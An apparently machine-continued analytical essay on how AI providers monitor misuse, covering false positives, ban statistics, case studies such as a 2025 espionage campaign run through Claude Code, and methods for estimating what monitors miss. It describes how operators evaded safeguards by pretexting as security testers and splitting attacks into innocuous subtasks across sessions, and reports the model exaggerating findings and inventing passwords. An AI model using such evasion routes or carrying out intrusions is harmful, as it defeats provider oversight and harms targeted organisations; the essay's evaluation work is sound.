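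At a precision of 0.9 percent, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about 99 percent of the time. People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss nearly every alert this way, which is known as alert fatigue. Even the sepsis alerts described earlier were correct several times as often as these.

Public evidence of overload at AI providers is indirect. On its appeals page, Anthropic warns of slower replies because of a recent launch and more email, and it was already asking for patience in a March 2025 version. These notices show delays in handling appeals, but not whether reviewers make more mistakes under pressure. A provider can test that by slipping conversations with known answers into the queue and measuring what share of the harmful ones reviewers recognise. If that share falls as the queue grows, reviewers may catch more misuse with a higher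 alert threshold.

### Thresholds after a launch

A threshold can become wrong even if nobody changes it. A new product may bring longer conversations or different users, and their harmless requests may score higher, as real users' prompts did with the jailbreak detectors described earlier. Each miss also does more harm when the model is more capable, so an old threshold may be too lenient even if the error rates stay the same.

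The public complaints concern filters that became stricter with a new model. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, users filed over 30 reports that month about harmless requests blocked in its programming tool, including requests about computational structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity, according to SC Media. These reports are weak evidence of the false-positive rate, since most affected users never file one and nobody knows how many requests there were. In a Cursor code editor forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply apparently from staff also described many false positives on legitimate code.

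An urgent repair to a classifier can also increase false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier that the company retrained after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. The new version blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

Before a launch, a provider can run the monitor on the new traffic without acting on its flags, then reset the threshold. Afterwards, the provider can apply a KS test to the monitor's scores each week. A change in the scores wouldn't show whether users or the monitor had changed, but it would be a reason to review a fresh random sample.

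### Groups that look suspicious

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose security researchers account for 1 percent of harmless conversations, and the monitor flags 30 percent of theirs but only 0.7 percent of everyone else's. The overall rate is about 1 percent, but 30 percent of the false alarms come from the researchers' conversations.

Some of this burden is deliberate. Anthropic planned for Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems, until it could better restrict access to trusted users. It also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a safety margin. More accurate classifiers could let the lower-risk work through but not penetration testing, because the text of an authorised attack may be identical to that of a criminal one. Other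 blocks look like errors. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reports that Claude's programming tool refused to look for interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers record changes to their code.

Verifying users helps with ambiguous requests because it tells the provider more about who is asking. A request from an account known to belong to a security company is less likely to be harmful, which justifies a higher alert threshold. Anthropic's verification programme aims to respond to applications within seven business days. Individuals can get access for defensive work such as analysing malware, but only organisations can get it for penetration testing. Some requests, such as those for ransomware, stay blocked for everyone. Approved users can contest a particular block through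 a form (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI has a similar programme. Its monitors sent requests to a weaker model when they detected suspicious cyber activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, and affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company plans to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests, so that one false alarm would no longer affect a user's other work.

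Verification leaves out some legitimate users. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and in August biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for professional research in virology or toxicology. Anthropic has introduced a verification programme for life scientists, but it covers other Claude models. Verified accounts are also more attractive to thieves. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require users with defensive access to replace API keys, the kind of credential stolen in the case above, with a login method that resists phishing.

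### Users who lose access by mistake

Providers sometimes ban users wrongly. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that about 11 percent of appeals against the company's bans succeeded in the first half of 2026, compared with 3 percent in the previous half-year. A provider should record which monitor and threshold led to each reversed ban. If most of these bans came from one classifier or affected one profession, the provider can correct the threshold, search for other users banned for the same reason and restore their accounts without waiting for them to appeal.

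## What misuse monitoring has caught and how to estimate what it missed

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans in each half-year, how many banned users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. The figures below come from the editions of its Transparency Hub published in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
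|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two half-years, and the Transparency Hub doesn't explain the rise or break the bans down by offence. The first two editions mention only violations of the Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses. The last two add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, which exclude countries such as China, Russia and Iran. A banned account may therefore have belonged to a ransomware author or to someone who used the service harmlessly from an unsupported country. The broader wording appeared one edition before the jump in bans, so it probably doesn't explain the increase.

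Fake accounts and identity checks may explain more. Resellers who offer Claude in unsupported countries create thousands of accounts, and Anthropic now bans accounts that fail an identity check after showing signs of abuse. No published figure shows how much either cause contributes. The 24,000 accounts behind the distillation campaigns described earlier would make up only 0.2 percent of the 11.4 million.

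Anthropic gives more detail about its reports of child abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for them. It reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025, then 15,079 "reports" in early 2026, which may be a different unit. The first two figures come from hash matching alone and the third adds classifiers, so part of the rise to 5,005 may reflect a new detector. But in early 2026 hash matches produced 12,614 of the reports and the classifier for new material only 2,018, so the classifier can't explain most of the growth.

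### Why a ban count doesn't measure misuse

If M is the number of accounts that really misuse a model, then

accounts banned = recall × M + innocent accounts banned

A provider that publishes only its number of correct bans doesn't reveal how many accounts misused the model or what share of them the monitor caught (its recall). For example, 100,000 correct bans could mean that 110,000 accounts misused the model and the monitor caught 91 percent of them, or that a million did and it caught 10 percent. If bans double, the cause may be twice as much misuse or twice the recall.

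The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people involved. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Faster detection can inflate the number of bans further. A reseller who replaces each banned account the next morning would add about 180 bans in six months if the provider caught every account within a day, but only one if the provider first noticed at the end of that period.

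Successful appeals are weak evidence of how many innocent users were banned. The 42,000 overturned bans equal 0.4 percent of all bans in early 2026. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true figure is probably much lower, because an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of spare accounts. But some innocent users must have given up or opened a new account, and reviewers must have rejected some valid appeals.

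A count of bans also leaves out any misuse in traffic that the monitor never read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Ban totals for those months would be the same whether or not anyone there asked for help with a weapon.

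### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The team compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

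Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network), and those accounts had an average risk score nearly ten points above the overall mean. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A simple calculation shows how much better it would have to be. Suppose the mix of attackers never changed, and the monitor became k times as likely to catch the riskier ones relative to the rest. Their share of the bans would become

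33.5k / (33.5k + 66.5)

which reaches 56.1 percent when k is about 2.5. An improvement that large in six months is possible for a new classifier, though nothing in the study shows that it happened. The team also points to more frequent requests for work inside a compromised network, such as listing its user accounts. These could reflect a real change in attackers' behaviour, but a detector that had become better at recognising such work would also find more of it.

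The selection of accounts creates another bias. The team chose accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, so it might have missed an attacker who spread a job over 20 accounts. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the techniques common among high-risk accounts, so a repeat of the study would probably find more of those techniques even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

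### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic has published a full report on one of the highest-risk users. In mid-September 2025, it detected what it later judged to be a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

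The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software then divided each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The software kept track of the whole attack and used the results of one session to plan the next. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

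Anthropic's only explanation of how it detected the operation is that the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It doesn't name a classifier, a cluster or a limit on volume. This most likely means that checks on individual requests failed and monitoring of activity over time succeeded. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in a web summary of the report and corrected this the next day.) No human could type several requests per second, but honest programmers also run many agents at once, so the rate alone would have been weak evidence of misuse.

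Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had run before it was detected. Claude worked on it in sessions spanning several days, so it lasted at least that long. MITRE ATT&CK dates the campaign to September 2025. If that date is exact, the campaign ran for about two weeks at most before detection, but the date may just be the month in which Anthropic noticed it.

Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four. Claude collected passwords, copied databases and sorted the stolen material by its value to intelligence services. In one example it also created a hidden account for later access, and the operators appear to have passed such access on to other teams. Anthropic didn't report which intrusions happened before it detected the operation. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so some may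 have stayed active for part of that time.

Some of the protection was accidental. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to spend time checking its claims. A more reliable model would have left less time to detect the misuse.

This campaign counts as a success in a list of detected campaigns, but it was at least partly a miss for a monitor meant to prevent break-ins. A yes-or-no entry can't show both, so a provider should also record the delay between the first harmful act and the first effective response.

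The case also shows the risk of searching only for unusual techniques. Guru and colleagues gave the operation the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because the software chained the techniques together with little human help.

### How other cases came to light

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The company's September 2026 report gives enough detail to trace some of the cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

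| Case | What raised the alarm | How long it had run | What happened before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project | Not stated | Daily broadcasts on local FM radio |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated | Posts on one platform, with no sign of a real audience |
| Articles for Russian state media | "Internal detections" | At least nine weeks | False claims about Moldova's president before an election |
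| About 70 fake news sites | An investigation already under way | At least 11 weeks | 8,913 articles, most with few real readers |
| Hidden access for virologists | A biology classifier | Not stated | The platform already served dozens of researchers |
| Attacks on European political groups | Not stated | About a month | Access to at least 14 organisations |
| Dating apps with undisclosed AI personas | Not stated | At least two weeks | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |

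The nine and 11 weeks are minimum estimates. Moldova voted on 28 September 2025, for example, and the report covers no disruption before December. Anthropic says it disrupted the network of news sites early, before the sites could build a real audience. That fairly describes the harm, but the sites had been publishing coordinated articles since at least 11 September.

In the virology case, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The blocked request alone would have revealed little, but investigators traced it to a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. The platform used a service that kept no conversations, which hid the content of its requests. After the bans, the platform's operator regained access within days and later rewrote the software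 to send biology questions to more permissive models. A ban can therefore improve a provider's statistics while the work continues elsewhere.

In the dating case, no individual exchange showed the fraud. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and neither the payments nor the claim that the personas were human appeared in the conversations. Over two weeks, the network sent about 2.36 million messages under more than 4,700 personas.

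Task splitting also worked for an Iranian user who built phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local computers with its own language model, so banning the consultant didn't shut it down.

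Anthropic warns that its published cases aren't typical misuse, because it picks the most notable and novel ones. Its August 2025 report was similarly selective, covering extortion with Claude Code, North Korean employment fraud and AI-written ransomware for sale. None of these cases shows how common ordinary fraud or harassment is. The term "internal detections" is also vague. It could cover a classifier, a rule about shared payment cards, or a clustering tool like Clio, which exposed the coordinated keyword accounts described earlier.

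OpenAI's reports are also collections of cases. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* summarises the February 2026 report. In a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, the criminals' messages claimed thousands of dollars in daily income and referred to hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI couldn't verify the income. Another user, connected with Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later submitted status reports describing a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on more than 300 platforms. If those reports were accurate, OpenAI had seen a small part of a large operation, and only because the user pasted them in. Help Net Security describes the reach and methods of these operations but not the signals that first led OpenAI to them.

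Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. This breadth makes it useful to defenders, but counting its cases wouldn't measure how well Google monitors Gemini.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate what a monitor missed, a provider has to look for misuse in some way that doesn't depend on the monitor. The most direct way is to draw random conversations and have people read them. If a share p of conversations is misuse, the chance of finding none in n random conversations is

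(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that remains plausible after a clean audit, which is roughly 3/n.

| Conversations read, with no misuse found | The rate may still be | Cases in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

At one minute per conversation, the last row would take a full-time reviewer about two and a half years.

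Suppose a monitor finds 60 real cases of misuse in a million conversations, and reviewers find none in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations. The monitor may still have missed as many as about 1,000 cases, so its recall could be anywhere from 6 to 100 percent. Finding no cases in a sample this size can rule out widespread misuse, but it doesn't show that a monitor for rare misuse works.

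A provider can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where the monitor was nearly suspicious. If group h contains Nₕ unflagged conversations, and reviewers find kₕ cases among nₕ of them, the estimated number of misses is

Σ Nₕ × kₕ / nₕ

Suppose unflagged conversations are split into two groups, the 10,000 with the highest scores and the other 980,000. Reviewers read 1,000 from the first group and find five cases of misuse, then read 2,000 from the second and find none. The estimate is 50 missed cases, all in the first group, but the second group could contain about 1,470. This sampling is an efficient way to find misuse that scored just below the threshold, which helps in setting the threshold, but it provides little information about misuse that received very low scores.

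The reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the misuse they read, the limit of 1,000 cases doubles to 2,000. If they mistake one harmless conversation in 1,000 for misuse, they will report about three cases in a sample of 3,000 that contains none, and the provider will estimate about 1,000 per million. When two reviewers disagree, a third should therefore read the conversation, at least if either of them called it misuse.

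To find operations like the dating network or the espionage campaign, the provider has to sample accounts, or groups of linked accounts, and give reviewers the whole history. Random sampling of accounts overrepresents campaigns with many accounts, because a campaign with 20 accounts is 20 times as likely to appear as a campaign with one. The provider can correct for this by giving less weight to campaigns with more accounts, if reviewers can find all of a campaign's accounts. These audits can't cover customers with zero-retention contracts.

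### Comparing two independent sources

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two lists of misuse. Suppose the monitor finds 60 confirmed cases, an independent source finds 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 24 of the source's 40 cases, so its estimated recall is 60 percent. If it also caught 60 percent of all cases, the total is

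60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different cases, which leaves an estimated 24 that neither found. This estimate is rough because there were only 40 cases to check against. The 95 percent interval for recall runs from about 45 to 74 percent, so the total could be anywhere from about 80 to 135 cases.

The method needs much less reading than a random audit, but it depends on several assumptions that are hard to meet.

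The sources must be independent, and every case must have some chance of being found. Suppose there are 200 cases, 100 careless and 100 well hidden. The monitor finds 60 percent of the careless cases, the other source finds 40 percent, and neither finds any of the hidden ones. The lists again contain 60 and 40 cases with 24 in common, so the provider would calculate a recall of 60 percent when the true figure is 30 percent. This failure is the most worrying because skilled groups plan to avoid every kind of attention that crude misuse attracts.

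Dependence can also make the estimated recall too low. A quick ban may stop an operation before anyone outside notices it. If quick bans keep half of the 24 shared cases off the outside source's list, the source reports 28 cases, of which the monitor found 12. The monitor's apparent recall then drops to 43 percent.

The provider must also recognise when two reports describe the same case. An outside researcher may know a network by its fake news sites, while the provider knows it by an account number. If the provider fails to match six of the 24 shared cases, estimated recall falls to 45 percent and the estimated total rises to 133. False reports in the source also make estimated recall too low. If eight of the source's 40 cases are false reports that the monitor rightly ignored, the correct recall is 24 out of 32, or 75 percent.

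Finally, both lists must cover the same period and the same kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two sources of cases for the services the act covers, the company's own detection systems and user reports. Lists from these two sources would probably overlap very little, because misuse in a private chat is often visible only to the person committing it, unlike an abusive post on a social network, which the victims can see.

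Outside tips are a more promising second source. In the September 2026 report, two of the nine influence operations began with a tip, and the other seven with Anthropic's own detections or investigations. Recall can't be calculated as seven out of nine, or 78 percent, because the denominator leaves out operations nobody found. The tips alone don't give a reliable estimate either. Both seem to have led to operations that Anthropic hadn't yet found, but a monitor with a recall of 78 percent would still miss two out of two about 5 percent of the time. The published cases also leave out successes, because a tip about an account that Anthropic has already banned produces no new investigation to report.

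Anthropic could avoid this selection bias by using its private log of tips. For each tip that proved correct, staff would check whether any monitor had flagged the accounts before the tip arrived. The share of tips for which one had would estimate the monitors' recall for the kinds of operation that outsiders can find. Later flags should not count because the companies share intelligence, and once OpenAI has warned Anthropic about a group, Anthropic's detection of that group is no longer independent.

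### Planting known cases

A provider can also stage misuse to test its monitor. Staff open test accounts, carry out known attacks among the live traffic and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 45 of 50, its recall on those attacks is 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 79 to 96 percent. Unlike an audit, this works even when real misuse is extremely rare.

The recall measured in a planted test depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of direct requests but only 20 percent of attacks split over several accounts. A test with nine direct requests for every split attack gives a recall of 87.5 percent. If the two kinds are equally common in real misuse, the true recall is 57.5 percent. The provider should therefore publish results for each kind of attack instead of a single average, and draw some of the test attacks from cases that earlier monitors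 missed. Even so, a planted test can't include techniques that the testers haven't thought of.

Test accounts must also look real. An account that is opened in the morning, paid for with a company card and used for an attack by noon may set off an alarm for reasons unrelated to the attack. Some test accounts need weeks of ordinary use before the attack. The attacks should run against simulated networks and ask for information that would be harmless if a reply were not blocked. The provider also has to remove these attacks from its public counts.

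Planted attacks can test the whole response as well as the classifier. Suppose a simulated intrusion is spread over three weeks and five accounts. The monitor flags one account on day 4, a reviewer reads the flag on day 6, and the provider blocks all five accounts on day 15. If the simulated attacker copied the first database on day 3, even the first flag came too late to prevent it, yet the case would count as a success in a table of detected cases. In such a test, the provider knows exactly when the attack began, a fact missing from the account of the espionage campaign.

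### Outside auditors and published estimates

A company that designs the test, runs the monitor and grades the results has many chances to make its monitoring look better than it is. An outside auditor could draw the random sample, keep the timing of planted attacks secret from the monitoring team and publish the results whatever they were. The auditor would need to read private conversations, or at least direct trusted staff who can, because cluster descriptions like those in the Anthropic Insights pilot aren't enough to check whether the monitor judged a particular conversation correctly.

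Some operations use more than one provider's models. The dating network, for example, used Claude for its personas and another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers. For such operations, an auditor with access to several providers could check how many of one provider's confirmed cases another had found on its own. This would still leave out operations that used openly available models, because no provider can see them.

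No major provider appears to publish a recall estimate for misuse in its live traffic. Anthropic publishes recall on test sets and the results of paid attempts to break its classifiers, but these only measure performance on collected or invited attacks. The closest it has come to an audit is a search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. Because the search started from a suspected group, its results can't be generalized to all users. Readers could still estimate recall for that group if Anthropic disclosed how many of the worrying efforts its monitors had flagged before the search.
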